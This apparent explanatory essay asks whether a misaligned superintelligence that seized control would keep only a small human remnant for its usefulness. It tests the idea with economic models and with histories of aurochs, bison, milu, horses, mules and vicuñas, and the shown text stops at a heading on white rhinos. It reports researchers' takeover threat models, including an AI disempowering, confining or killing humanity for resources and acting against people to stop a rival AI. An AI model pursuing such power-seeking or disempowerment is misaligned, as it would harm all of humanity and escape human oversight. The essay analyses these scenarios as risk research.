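# Would an AI that kept humans for their usefulness keep only a small remnant?

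## What is the claim about remnants and reserves?

Researchers who study the long-term risks of artificial intelligence often consider an AI that takes control of the world and cares nothing for human welfare. Most of them ask whether humanity would survive, but a smaller group of writers asks what form its survival would take. Some hope that the AI would keep people because they remained useful to it. Others answer that usefulness would protect very few people, because the AI could get what it needed from a remnant (a tiny surviving fraction of the population) living in a reserve (a bounded area that its inhabitants cannot freely leave). This arrangement is usually compared to a zoo.

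This picture appears earlier in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, a list of possible futures that comes from the physicist Max Tegmark. In its "Zookeeper" scenario, an all-powerful AI keeps some humans around, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, grades Tegmark's scenarios from the human point of view and rates Zookeeper "very bad", one step above the scenario in which everyone dies.

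### Value as a means and value for its own sake

The dispute depends on the philosophical distinction between instrumental value, which a thing has as a means to something else, and intrinsic value, which it has for its own sake.

Laying hens are a clear example of instrumental value. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that people have no more efficient way to make eggs than to have chickens lay them. A company that cares only about eggs therefore has a reason to keep chickens for as long as they are the cheapest source of eggs.

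Horses illustrate intrinsic value. Soares (2023) notes in *But why would the AI kill us?* that the horse population fell dramatically after the invention of the car, and that the horses that outlasted their economic use are around because some people care about horses and enjoy having them. An owner who was fond of a working horse in 1900 may well have valued it both for its work and for its own sake, and the car replaced only the work.

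### Why an AI might displace people without hating them

A superintelligence is an AI much better than people at practically every intellectual task. A misaligned AI has goals that conflict with the ones its makers intended. Neither definition involves malice. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) repeats the philosopher Nick Bostrom's standard illustration, in which an AI with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible turns first the Earth and then growing parts of the universe into paperclips.

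The reasoning behind the example is called instrumental convergence. Power and resources help with almost any goal, so almost any agent has a reason to gather them. People hold some of those resources and could interfere. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) report in *Misalignment or misuse?* that researchers usually conclude that a misaligned AI able to disempower humanity would have a good instrumental reason to do so.

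Death could then come as a side effect. Yudkowsky's line is that the AI neither hates nor loves you, "but you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". Soares adds that the AI could kill people without touching their atoms, because the Earth would freeze if the AI enclosed the sun to capture its energy. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considers misaligned AIs that have seized effectively all power and have no motive to keep people alive. He expects everyone to die in that case, probably because industrial expansion would wreck the habitat, perhaps to the point of boiling the oceans. Soares also gives a reason for an AI to act against humanity deliberately, which is that people who have built one superintelligence might build a second that could rival the first.

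*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) contains the objection that these scenarios assume one overriding goal, which evolved agents such as humans do not have, and that a language model gets most of its values from the people who wrote its training texts. If that is right, complete indifference to humans is less likely, although an AI with a mix of half-human values could still come into conflict with people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking by misaligned AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. The question about remnants arises only if a misaligned AI does take power.

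### The hope of being useful, and Beyman's reply

Thompson, an economist, gives the hope an exact form. The AI in the model puts zero weight on human welfare. It wants zinc, and people produce zinc. Suppose that they can neither punish the AI nor escape from it. In each period it can seize everything, which brings it *S*, or take a moderate share, which brings it *T*. After a seizure people have little incentive to produce, so every later seizure brings only *s*. Let *δ* be the AI's discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher the more patient the AI is. Taking the moderate share for ever is then worth *T*/(1 − *δ*), and seizing everything is worth *S* + *δs*/(1 − *δ*). The AI does at least as well with the moderate share when

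*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*,

which means that the discounted value of the lost output is at least as large as the immediate gain from taking it all. Thompson thinks a digital mind with no natural lifespan would probably be patient enough.

The algebra is correct, but the model assumes that people are worth taxing. Thompson defends this assumption with comparative advantage, arguing that even an AI that is better than people at making zinc might leave the zinc to them and use its own computing power on harder problems. Soares replies that a sufficiently capable AI stops trading with you once it can rearrange your atoms into a better trading partner. The model also represents humanity as a single producer, with no headcount, so if a tenth of the population could supply the same zinc, the inequality would give the AI no reason to keep the rest.

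AI Impacts has published two less formal versions of the hope. *We don't trade with ants* answers people who compare humans facing a superintelligence with ants facing humans. It argues that ants could do useful work for people if the two species could communicate. Humans and AIs can communicate, so perhaps people would not become useless as easily as the comparison suggests. The other argument is that an AI which killed everyone at once, in something like today's society, would probably doom itself. That seems plausible, but only for as long as machines depend on human labour. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the hope almost entirely. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* they cite chess, where a human working with an AI plays better than a human alone but worse than the AI alone.

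*An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* (Miller, Häggström, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2023) is an open letter that offers a future AI self-interested reasons to spare humanity. In a 2023 reply on the web forum LessWrong, Alex Beyman grants that a few of these reasons are valid. An AI might, for instance, keep people in case it found a use for them later. But Beyman argues that this would justify keeping only a small number of people, just as conserving three-toed sloths requires a few thousand sloths rather than a billion. An AI that wanted to keep the human species available would need a population with enough genetic variety to last, and would have no reason to provide for billions. Beyman would put these few thousand people in an O'Neill cylinder, a large rotating space habitat, where they would need fewer resources and the AI could shut off life support if they made trouble.

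The sloth comparison works well against one sort of reason for keeping a species, the wish that it go on existing, because any population big enough to last satisfies that wish. (Beyman offers no calculation for "a few thousand", and biologists' estimates of the minimum viable population, the smallest with a stated chance of surviving for a stated time, vary a good deal.) But people who want eggs get more of them from each extra hen, so they keep hens in the billions. The reply therefore holds for people only if an AI's uses for them are more like conserving sloths than producing eggs, and Beyman mostly takes this for granted.

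### Three claims in one

The claim about remnants and reserves is that the human population an AI kept would be small, confined, and degraded, meaning altered or stripped of what made it worth having. Writers tend to make these three predictions together, but any of them can be true without the others.

A population's size, confinement and degradation are separate matters. Battery hens are numerous despite being confined, and a few thousand people could be free to roam an intact Earth. Van Belle imagines an AI setting up a "zoo" or Garden of Eden in which people live happily and fulfilled, which would be confinement without much degradation, at least for those who did not mind being confined. In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, Yudkowsky and Soares raise the possibility of an AI that breeds a new kind of human with music or loneliness removed, which it could do whether it kept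 eight thousand people or eight billion.

Nobody has observed a misaligned superintelligence, so all the evidence about how one would treat people is argument and analogy. Van Belle acknowledges that no empirical evidence supports the moral principles that the paper proposes for such minds, and Greenblatt calls the topic "very speculative". Yudkowsky and Soares warn in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* that people have never met anything quite like AI and that many ordinary intuitions about behaviour will not carry over. That warning applies to their own analogy with hens as well as to more hopeful predictions. Still, some steps in the argument concern things other than AI, such as biology and the economics of keeping animals, and facts about those are available.

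The prediction that the population would be small depends on how the benefit to the AI changes as the number of people grows. It looks strong if the first few thousand people supply nearly all of the benefit, but it would look weak if some use of people kept yielding more as their number grew and nothing else could meet that use with fewer resources. Population biology helps estimate how small the population could be, and the numbers of horses and other animals before and after people stopped needing them give a rough precedent.

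Whether an AI would confine people depends on how many more resources a free population would need than an enclosed one, and on whether free people could harm the AI. Soares thinks it would be easier to take people apart than to build monitoring good enough to stop them from making a rival AI. A commenter on the same essay disagrees, arguing that several superintelligent police for every human would use little energy compared with the humans' own bodies. If the commenter is right, danger alone would not force an AI to confine people, though it is questionable how free people under that many police would be.

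Whether the AI would degrade the people it kept depends on what it wanted from them and whether it could get that without the rest of a human life. Farm animals are the obvious evidence, since breeders have changed them a great deal to get more of one product. The standard for judging degradation is also unclear, because an altered population might be quite content with a condition that people alive now might regard as a terrible loss.

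### Keeping people for use and keeping them out of slight care

Beyman's argument depends on humans being useful. A separate hope is that a misaligned AI would care about people a little for their own sake, and that this would be enough to keep them alive. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano makes this case in a reply to Soares. He guesses that killing humanity would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources it could eventually reach, so even a tiny preference for or against human survival would matter more than the gain. For comparison, he puts a trillionth of humanity's own resources at about $100 a year, and most societies spend far more than that on goals they hardly think about. Greenblatt argues similarly and puts the chance that AIs would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive at perhaps 85%.

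The two motives could lead to different outcomes. An AI that keeps people for their usefulness needs only as many as the use requires, and it has a reason to change them if that makes them more useful. It will also stop keeping them once it finds a substitute. An AI that cares about the particular people now alive would want to keep all of them, and no substitute would do. Someone who thinks slight care is likely can therefore accept everything Beyman says about sloths and still expect billions of people to live.

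That does not mean they would live well. Greenblatt notes that an AI that cared very slightly about people might still destroy the biosphere and keep them in a shelter, or keep them only as uploads, which are minds run as software from brain scans. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's other preferences to distort any small preference it had about people, just as human conservationists, given the means, might edit agonising parasites out of nature. An AI that liked humans would probably want to change them in some ways. Yudkowsky and Soares regard all of this as a side issue, since they argue in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* that extinction is overwhelmingly more likely than any form of preservation.

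Greenblatt's "small motivation" could itself be instrumental. One of its possible sources is that another party, such as an alien civilisation, cares about humans and would pay the AI to keep them alive. The AI would then value people only for what it could get in exchange for them, and how many it kept, and in what state, would depend on what the buyer was willing to pay for.

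## Why would usefulness call for few individuals rather than many?

As the sloths and hens illustrate, having a use for an animal does not determine how many a keeper will want. That depends on marginal value, the value one more individual adds. A keeper who cares only about use will add individuals until the next one would be worth no more than the resources needed to keep it.

Suppose a farmer keeps cats to deal with 1,000 mice, and each cat catches a tenth of the mice that the cats before it missed. The first cat catches 100. The eleventh has only about 350 left to hunt and catches about 35, and the thirty-first catches about 4. The later cats hunt as well as the first, but they have fewer mice to catch. If keeping a cat costs the farmer as much as the food 20 mice eat, the farmer should stop at sixteen cats. Economists call this kind of benefit saturating because it approaches a ceiling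 as the number grows.

### A model with a ceiling

A simple model gives a sense of how tightly saturation can limit numbers. Let *N* be the number of individuals and *V* the most benefit that any number of them could provide. A third quantity, *k*, sets how quickly the benefit approaches that ceiling. The benefit is then

*V*(1 − *e*^(−*N*/*k*)),

where *e* is about 2.718. The first *k* individuals supply 63% of *V*, and each further *k* supply 63% of whatever is still missing. (For the farmer's cats, *k* is about 9.5.) Each individual costs *c* to keep, so the total cost is *cN*.

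When there are already *N* individuals, one more adds about (*V*/*k*)*e*^(−*N*/*k*). The keeper should stop when this has fallen to *c*, which happens at

*N* = *k* ln(*V*/(*ck*)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table uses made-up values: *V* = 1,000,000, *k* = 500 and *c* = 1.

| Individuals | Total benefit | Value of one more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2,000 |
| 500 | 632,000 | 736 |
| 1,000 | 865,000 | 271 |
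| 2,000 | 982,000 | 37 |
| 3,000 | 997,500 | 5 |
| 3,800 | 999,500 | 1 |

The best number is about 3,800. If keeping an individual took a tenth of the resources, the best number would rise only to about 4,950, and each further tenfold drop would add about 1,150. A tenfold rise in *V*, the value the keeper places on the service, has exactly the same effect. Keeping eight billion people would be best on this curve only if *V*/(*ck*) had nearly seven million digits. There is no limit only if keeping people takes no resources at all, and in that case the keeper also gains nothing by getting rid of anyone.

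The result is much more sensitive to *k*. If *k* is 5,000 instead of 500, the best number to keep is about 26,500, and if *k* is 500,000, it is about 347,000. If *k* is a million or more, the upkeep of even the first individual is at least as great as the value it adds, so the keeper has no reason to keep any.

If the benefit instead grows in proportion to *N*, each individual adds the same amount *b*. The keeper then wants as many individuals as there is room for if *b* is larger than *c*, the cost of keeping each one, and none if *c* is larger. A workforce of billions that brings in 1.01 for each 1.00 of cost is worth keeping in full, but if a rival technology lowers the 1.01 to 0.99, the keeper has no reason to retain a single worker. Proportional usefulness can therefore support a far larger population than saturating usefulness, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone is kept.

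There are also curves in between, and they weaken Beyman's argument. Suppose the benefit grows with the square root of *N*. Each individual still adds less than the one before, but the total has no ceiling. A square-root curve that gave a best number of 3,800 at a cost of 1 would give 380,000 at a cost of 0.1 and 38 million at a cost of 0.01. Beyman's conclusion therefore requires the benefit to level off almost completely within the first few thousand individuals, which is a stronger condition than each extra person adding less.

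### Species as sources of drugs

Economists have studied a real case of this problem, the use of wild species as sources of medicines. In the early 1990s many conservationists hoped that drug companies would pay to protect rainforests. The economist R. David Simpson recalls in the Breakthrough Institute's *The Trouble with Ecosystem Services* that Merck paid Costa Rica's National Biodiversity Institute a million dollars up front, and promised royalties, for access to its collections. The Costa Rican institute's director speculated that such deals would soon earn the country more than the $300 million a year it made from coffee.

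Simpson, Sedjo and Reid (1996), in *Valuing Biodiversity for Use in Pharmaceutical Research*, set out to calculate an upper limit on what one more species was worth to the searchers. In their model a company looking for a particular drug tests species one at a time. Each test costs *c* and has the same small probability *p* of success. A success is worth *R* and ends the search, since finding the same drug twice is no better than finding it once. An additional species therefore matters only if all *N* of the others fail, and its value is

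(*pR* − *c*)(1 − *p*)^*N*,

the expected profit from testing it multiplied by the chance that the company ever needs to.

Costello and Ward (2007), in *Search, bioprospecting, and biodiversity conservation*, list the inputs to this formula: 250,000 plant species, a success rate of 1 in 83,333, a payoff of $450 million and a cost of $3,600 per test. The expected profit from a test is $1,800. The chance that every other species fails is about 5%, so the last species is worth about $90 in a single search. With ten or eleven searches a year forever, and future money discounted at 10% a year, that comes to roughly $9,400 per species.

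Landowners make decisions about hectares, so Simpson and colleagues also needed to know how many species each additional hectare supports. They used a standard rule from ecology in which doubling the area of a habitat raises its number of species by only about a fifth. They valued the last hectare at about $21 in western Ecuador, the richest of the eighteen threatened regions they considered, and at 20 cents in California.

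This is the saturation model again. When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)^*N* is almost exactly *e*^(−*pN*), so *k* is 1/*p*, or 83,333 species. The world has three times that many plant species, 250,000 in all. On the same figures, they are worth about $15 billion in total to the searchers. That averages $60,000 each, more than six times the value of the last species. Losing half of them would cost the searchers only about 18% of the total. Simpson and Sedjo (1996), in *Investments in Biodiversity Prospecting and Incentives for Conservation*, compare this to the paradox of diamonds and water. Nobody can live without water, but it is cheap because one more litre makes little difference to people who have plenty.

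Simpson (1997), in *Biodiversity Prospecting*, explains why a species is worth little when useful compounds are either very common or very rare. If many species produce the compound a company wants, as tea and coffee both produce caffeine, any one of them is redundant, and if hardly any produce it, a given species almost certainly doesn't. The 1996 calculation used the success rate that makes the last species as valuable as possible. At a rate ten times higher, the last species would be worth less than a millionth of a dollar, because the company would be nearly certain to find its drug before testing that species. At a rate below 1 in 125,000, the expected payoff from a test would not cover its cost.

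Rausser and Small (2000), in *Valuing Research Leads*, objected that nobody searches in random order, because biologists have clues about where to look. A fern that thrives among swarms of insects may have evolved a pesticide, and researchers found one anticoagulant after screening venom from only 70 snake species. A promising lead is valuable because it spares the company the cost of testing poor ones. Suppose there are unlimited ordinary leads and one lead that is ten times as likely to succeed. Trying that lead first saves ten ordinary tests on average and costs one, so it is worth the price of nine tests. This value does not shrink however many ordinary leads there are, and it does not grow with the value of the drug, because the company would have found the drug anyway. In their simulation, land in western Ecuador was worth $9,177 a hectare, which might well be enough to save it.

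Clues about which sites were most promising explained little of the gap between $21 and $9,177. When Costello and Ward reran the Rausser and Small model with the sites in random order, western Ecuador was still worth $8,836, and with the least promising sites first it was worth $8,455. Nearly all of the gap came from other assumptions that neither side had defended. The biggest was the number of substitutes. Rausser and Small had left out every species outside the eighteen regions, which cut the total from 250,000 to 39,605 and raised values by a factor of 12.5. They had also treated each additional hectare as if it held only new species, when many of its species also live on neighbouring land, and this raised values by a factor of 4. Costello and Ward then took ranges for each quantity from the scientific literature and got an average of $1.23 a hectare for the richest region, or $14 if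 some species are more promising than others and companies test those first. The most favourable combination of values gave $300.

Events have mostly supported the low estimates. Simpson, a party to the dispute, reports that Merck ended its agreement with Costa Rica and in 2011 gave away the collections it had acquired.

These prices may be too low for an AI that owned the whole economy. A drug company captures only part of the benefit of a new drug, and patients get much of the rest, but such an AI would get all of it. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *The Value of Forest Ecosystems* describes a similar objection from the economists Timo Göschl and Timothy Swanson, who argue that the value to the whole economy greatly exceeds the value to the firm. Simpson and Craft (1996), in *The Social Value of Using Biodiversity in New Pharmaceutical Product Research*, counted patients' benefits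 as well as profits, and allowed for drugs that are only partial substitutes for one another. Their figure for western Ecuador was $2,888 a hectare, about 140 times the earlier one. Even so, they found that a catastrophic loss of species would cost drug research very little compared with the output of the world economy.

How far this applies to people depends on how well one person can substitute for another. Where people are interchangeable for the AI's purpose, one more person adds as little value as one more plant species. Clues about who is likely to be useful would not make ordinary people worth more to the AI. Rausser and Small agree that species with no special promise have almost no value to searchers. An AI that could pick out the most useful people would have a reason to keep them, and would lose little by letting the others go.

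The same models suggest that the losses would eventually stop, because each surviving species becomes more valuable as its substitutes disappear, until it is worth protecting. Costello and Ward estimate that if extinctions left only 62,500 plant species, the average value of the richest land would rise from about $1 to $700 a hectare. This is good support for the remnant in Beyman's argument, provided that a few people would be enough for the AI's purposes.

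### Bees and almonds

One optimistic argument about misaligned AI is that humans may be to AI as bees are to humans. People could exterminate bees, and bees sting, but people who understand pollination want bees to flourish and protect them out of pure self-interest. A bee that worried about the growing power of humans 12,000 years ago would have overrated the danger. Similarly, according to the argument, an AI might look after people just because they could be useful later.

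Kleijn, Winfree and colleagues (2015), in *Delivery of crop pollination services is an insufficient argument for wild pollinator conservation*, combined 90 studies of the wild bees that visit crops and found that these bees add more than $3,000 a hectare to the value of the crops they pollinate, so the first half of the argument is right. But about 2% of the bee species in the regions they studied made almost 80% of the visits, and threatened species rarely appeared on crops. The main pollinators are common species that cope well with farmland, and farmers can increase their numbers with simple measures such as planting flowers. Kleijn and colleagues concluded that people who want to conserve the full variety of bees need reasons other than pollination.

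Farmers often don't need any wild bees. Almond growers in California rent hives of European honeybees, which trucks bring in when the trees flower and then take to the next crop. Simpson puts the rent at about $450 an acre a year. Native bees would need habitat all year, on land that can sell for $25,000 an acre. He calculates that even on generous assumptions, a grower would set aside at most an eighth of the land for them. He suggests that where a natural service is valuable enough to justify setting land aside, the reason may be that it needs very little land.

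However, almond growers use an enormous number of bees. One company with nearly 20,000 hectares of almonds used to rent about 80,000 colonies a year, at a cost of $10 million. A colony contains thousands of bees, so that is at least hundreds of millions of bees for one crop and one company. The 2% in the pollination study is a share of species, so it isn't evidence against keeping useful bees in vast numbers.

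A flower needs only so many visits from bees, so extra hives in a fully pollinated orchard add almost nothing. But a second orchard of the same size needs as many hives as the first. In the model's terms, *k* grows with the size of the job. If an AI used people for a task it repeated in many places, and each place needed its own people, the number it kept would grow with its operations. The number would stay the same if the AI could learn what it wanted from one group and apply the result everywhere.

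### When usefulness calls for large numbers

Usefulness most clearly calls for large numbers when the keeper wants bulk output, because each individual adds to the total and the keeper can always use more. Simpson remarks, half-joking, that people have set aside very large areas for the services of one kind of ecosystem, the farm. He argues in *The Price of Biodiversity*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that growers can make more from almost any wild forest product by clearing out the species that compete with it. For example, stands of the palm that yields tagua nuts, which manufacturers make into buttons, look little like undisturbed forest because their users have weeded out the plants they can't sell. Demand for bulk output therefore protects large numbers of whatever produces it, but works against everything else on the same land.

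Human demand for most products is limited, since people will eat only so many eggs. An AI that wanted an unlimited amount of something, like the zinc in Thompson's model, might never reach such a limit. The usefulness of people to it would then grow in proportion to their number, and the case for keeping each person would depend on whether that person produced more than the best alternative use of the same resources. If workers were interchangeable, the result would be the same for all of them, so a machine that did the work with slightly fewer resources would remove the case for keeping any of them.

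A second reason to keep more than the bare minimum is insurance against loss. Suppose that an AI needs one group of 3,800 people, and that any group has a 10% chance of dying out over some period. If the groups fail independently, each extra group divides the risk of losing them all by ten, so six groups, with only 22,800 people in total, reduce that risk to one in a million. But if a single event could kill all the groups, adding more of them in the same place would help very little, and the AI would do better to spread them out or protect them from different dangers.

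The Convention on Biological Diversity's report also treats the variety of forest species as insurance. It calculates a fair premium as the probability of a loss multiplied by the value of what would be lost. That premium is small for the first losses and rises as the forest shrinks, as in the drug models. Such insurance gives an AI a reason to keep several groups, or one varied group, but if a few thousand people can satisfy a use, caution does not give the AI a reason to keep billions.

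The remaining reason is uncertainty about what will turn out to matter. Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping something in case a use for it appears later. In 1952, Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed a rule for protecting such options, called the safe minimum standard, and Richard Bishop developed it in 1978. The rule is to keep enough of a species to avoid irreversible loss unless the cost is unacceptably high.

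Suppose that preserving a species costs *x*, and that the species might contain a cure worth *y*. Letting it die out could lose as much as *y*, while preserving it can lose at most *x*. Bishop reasons that anyone who wants to minimize the worst possible loss should therefore preserve the species whenever *x* is less than *y*, however unlikely the cure is. This is a strong argument against extinction, and an AI that reasoned cautiously might well accept it. But the standard requires preserving only a minimum number of individuals, and Beyman's remnant would satisfy it.

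The standard would protect far more people if the AI thought of each person, and not just the species, as irreplaceable. Perhaps some rare person has a trait or knowledge that the AI will one day need, and it can't tell who. The search model covers this case if *p* is the chance that any given person is the right one. If one person in a thousand would do, *k* is 1,000 and a few thousand people are usually enough. If only one in a billion would do, *k* is a billion. In that case, if finding the right person is worth a trillion times what it takes to keep one person, the best number to keep is 6.9 billion, most of the people now alive. If it is worth only a billion times as much, the best number falls to zero, because the search is no longer worth starting.

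So pure usefulness would save billions of people under some conditions, but they look rather special. The trait must be extremely rare and enormously valuable, and the AI must be unable to find out who has it without keeping everyone. The last condition seems the hardest to meet. In the drug models, a species is valuable as a lead only until the company has tested it. Rausser and Small found that cheaper testing lowers the value even of promising leads, and a superintelligence could probably test people with little effort.

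Stored samples can also replace living populations. The Convention on Biological Diversity's report reproduces a survey by Swanson of the genetic material that plant-breeding companies use in research. Wild species and traditional crop varieties supplied 6.5% of it, and nearly two-thirds of that share came from gene banks and the rest from plants where they grow. Testing and storage work less well for uses nobody has thought of yet, because the AI would not know what to test for or which details to record. For those uses, it would have to keep either the people or a record of them containing everything it might later want.

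## What happened to animals that were kept because they were useful?

People have kept useful animals for thousands of years, and that history offers a rough test of the idea that the type of use determines how many a keeper will want. Some cases fit the idea well, but others don't, including the vicuña, a wild relative of the llama. Villagers shear vicuñas and release them, and vicuña numbers have risen about fiftyfold since the 1960s.

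### Royal game

The aurochs was the wild ancestor of domestic cattle. By the thirteenth century, Poland's aurochs lived only in Masovia, the region around Warsaw, whose princes banned everyone else from hunting them. The kings of Poland later kept the ban and hunted sparingly themselves. *The Ancient Aurochs* (Słomski, 2011) reports that King Sigismund I provided the last herd, in the forest of Jaktorów, with food and care all year round. An old newspaper article, *Europe's extinct aurochs*, reports that the herd had thirty animals in 1564. The last cow died of natural causes in 1627.

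The kings were still interested in aurochs, but from the sixteenth century on, people took more and more from the forest and farmland replaced much of it, according to Olaczek's *Puszcza Bolimowska*. IFLScience adds overhunting and diseases caught from domestic cattle to the suspected causes of the aurochs' decline, and Archaeology's *Raise a Toast to the Aurochs* (2019) suggests that noblemen's taste for large drinking horns may have contributed. The Crown paid for feed and protection but was apparently unwilling to give up the timber and farmland that a larger herd needed.

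The European bison was kept in a similar way, and for longer. By the end of the eighteenth century the species survived only in the Caucasus and in the Białowieża Forest, on what is now the border between Poland and Belarus. Polish kings and later Russian tsars reserved the Białowieża bison for their own hunts. Foresters had to put out hay for them every winter from 1700. By about 1900 the forest was the private property of the tsar's family, whose managers supplied nearly 1,000 tonnes of fodder a year, about a tonne and a half for each bison.

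Foresters reported 350 bison early in the nineteenth century, 1,898 in 1857, 380 in 1889 and 747 in 1901. The 1857 figure is doubtful, because officials had reprimanded the wardens for reporting declines in 1821 and 1822, and the next seven counts all rose. The tsars also used bison as gifts and scientific specimens. *European bison specimens from 1811−1914 in European science collections* (2017) records 56 that hunters shot for research and 72 that they caught alive for zoos and for taming and crossbreeding experiments.

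The First World War ended the protection. German soldiers killed hundreds of bison, and hungry local people probably poached the last nine, Mongabay (2015) reports. By 1919 the forest had none, and hunters killed the last of the Caucasus population in 1927. Today's bison all descend from 13 captive animals, 12 of them from Białowieża, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Europe Once Had Bison, and now They're Making a Comeback*. By 2017 about 5,000 were living free again. According to the *Fact Sheet on European Bison Migration in Białowieża, Poland* from CMS, the international convention on migratory species, the Polish part of Białowieża has 870 bison, and managers still put out hay in winter to stop them leaving the forest, although about half of the forest's bison visit the surrounding farmland anyway.

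Père David's deer, or milu, lived in an enclosure even more like the one Beyman imagines. Hunters had nearly wiped out the species by about AD 200. For centuries afterwards, according to Scientific American's *After 1,000 years, the milu returns to the wild*, it existed only in a walled park near Beijing where only the emperor could hunt. In 1894 a flood breached the walls, starving people ate the deer that escaped, and only 20 to 30 remained. Foreign troops killed or carried off the rest in 1900, according to China Daily.

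By then, dozens of milu had gone to European zoos and parks, where only 18 survived. Sixth Tone reports that the 11th Duke of Bedford paid to bring these together at his estate, Woburn Abbey. His family's herd supplied 22 deer to China in 1985, and China now has more than 14,000. It is still unusual for milu to live outside a reserve. A photographer who has followed the deer for 17 years told Fortune (2025) that he had never before seen a group like the 400 or more now gathered outside one.

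All three histories resemble Beyman's prediction. In each, a powerful keeper wanted something that a small herd could supply, and the herd was small. Hunting, live capture and poaching together took fewer than nine bison a year from Białowieża between 1889 and 1915, so the tsars probably had little use for 100,000. But nobody seems to have decided that thirty aurochs or 700 bison were enough. The herds were about as large as the remaining forest and the feed allowed, and the tsars' managers worked hard to enlarge theirs.

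All three reserves also failed. A superintelligence would presumably not lose its people to a flood or a hungry army, so its remnant might last much longer. The rescues are more informative. The duke and the conservationists who rebuilt the herds had no stake in royal hunting, and without them the bison and the milu would have gone extinct, as the aurochs did. It helped, though, that zoos had wanted specimens, a use that requires only a handful of animals.

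### Working horses and mules

The number of horses and mules on farms in the United States fell 87%, from almost 26 million in 1920 to fewer than 3.4 million in 1958, according to the government economist Csorba (1959) in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*. Over roughly the same period, the number of tractors rose from about 246,000 to nearly 4.7 million (Southeast AgNet, 2026). Farmers paid for the animals' upkeep themselves, and a tractor did the work faster and for less money. Csorba cites a 1943 study in the South in which switching from mules to a tractor cut the operating cost of some jobs by up to half.

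The decline in numbers sped up, from about 3% a year until 1940 to 6% a year in the 1940s and 10% a year from 1950 to 1958. Small cotton and tobacco farms in the South kept their animals longest, because a tractor and its implements cost too much for a few acres. But two-thirds of the farms that still worked horses or mules in 1956 used them for fewer than ten days that year.

Some horses and mules died of old age, and the farmers did not replace them. Many others became pet food. Federally inspected plants slaughtered about 19,000 horses and mules for animal food in 1940 and more than 357,000 in 1952. The total from 1948 to 1958 was about 2.7 million.

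Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, gives two reasons why machines replaced horses so completely. Engines were better than horses by about the same factor at every job, so horses were not relatively good at any of them. Machines also made food and transport so cheap that a horse's work no longer paid for its upkeep. The small Southern farms were a partial and temporary exception. Tabarrok expects human workers to do better than horses did, but whether they would depends on what an AI would still need people for.

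However, horses did not shrink to a remnant in the United States, which still has millions of them though it hardly needs them for work. The combined number of horses and mules fell to a low of just over 3 million in 1960. A hobby website, Cowboy Way's *Horse and Mule Population In The USA*, gives a later, undated estimate of about 10.3 million horses. The two figures may not be comparable, since the older counts probably cover only animals on farms.

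Most horse owners probably keep horses because they like them, as Soares suggested. Farmer Mac, which finances American agriculture, observes that many owners have urban backgrounds and little experience of farms, while ranches are once again replacing horses with machines. Riding is also a use, but machines are much less likely to replace horses for riding than they were for ploughing, because a motorbike is no substitute for someone who wants to spend the afternoon with a horse.

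Mules are a good comparison because they pulled the same ploughs, but far fewer people keep them for pleasure. There were nearly 6 million in 1925, and *6 Million Mules* (Klinkenborg, 2017) gives 28,000 for 2007. That looks too low, but even if the true number were ten times as high, the population would have fallen by 95%. Mules are also sterile, so their numbers drop quickly once breeders lose interest. Of all the animals here that lost their use, mules were probably the ones people valued most purely for their work, and only the aurochs has recovered less.

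### Vicuñas

The vicuña lives high in the Andes and grows very fine wool. The Inca considered it sacred and forbade anyone to kill it. Smithsonian Magazine reports that about once every four years they rounded up thousands, sheared them and took the wool for the nobility. After the Spanish conquest, hunters killed the animals for the same wool. The International Trade Centre puts the earlier population at about 2 million, and by the 1960s only about 10,000 remained.

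Using vicuñas for their fleece therefore led to both good protection and near-extinction, depending on who controlled the animals. A hunter who spares a vicuña leaves it for the next hunter, whereas a village with the sole right to shear it will get another fleece later. Peru's 1967 recovery plan relied on this incentive. In the National Wildlife Federation's *Return of the Golden Fleece*, the plan's head, Antonio Brack, said that conservation in so poor a country had to put money in people's wallets and called any other approach "pure romanticism."

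Peru's vicuñas increased from 10,000 in 1969 to more than 200,000 in 2012, according to CITES, the convention that regulates international trade in endangered species. (The National Wildlife Federation gives a lower starting point of 6,000.) Bolivia's increased from about 3,000 to 163,331 by 2018. The world total is now around 500,000, still only a quarter of the earlier estimate. Communities round up the animals and shear them alive in a chaku, which Vilá and Arzamendia (2022) describe in *Weaving a vicuña shawl*. Some vicuñas live on farms and ranches, which Gordon, McNiell and colleagues also cover in *Vicuña and guanaco fibres for luxury*.

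The vicuña is the best counterexample to the prediction that useful animals end up few and confined. People can keep many vicuñas unconfined partly because the animals find their own food on high, dry pasture and so cost little to keep. Bolivia's yearly income from vicuña fibre ranged from about $32,000 to $912,000 between 2007 and 2018, according to a CITES fact sheet (2019). Even the best year comes to less than $6 for each vicuña in the 2018 count, which would pay for little fencing or feed.

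Income from vicuñas was also erratic while their population grew steadily, so money cannot fully explain the recovery. According to People Not Poaching's *Saving vicuñas from over-exploitation*, a trade ban and a treaty between the Andean countries came first, and regulated sales began only once the recovery was under way. Vilá and Arzamendia credit the care of local communities as well as the law. The Long Now Foundation reports that anyone who owns vicuña habitat in Peru must register a plan for protecting the animals.

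An AI that gained a little from each free-living person might similarly leave a great many people alone, but only if it had no better use for the land, and people take up much more room than vicuñas do.

### White rhinos

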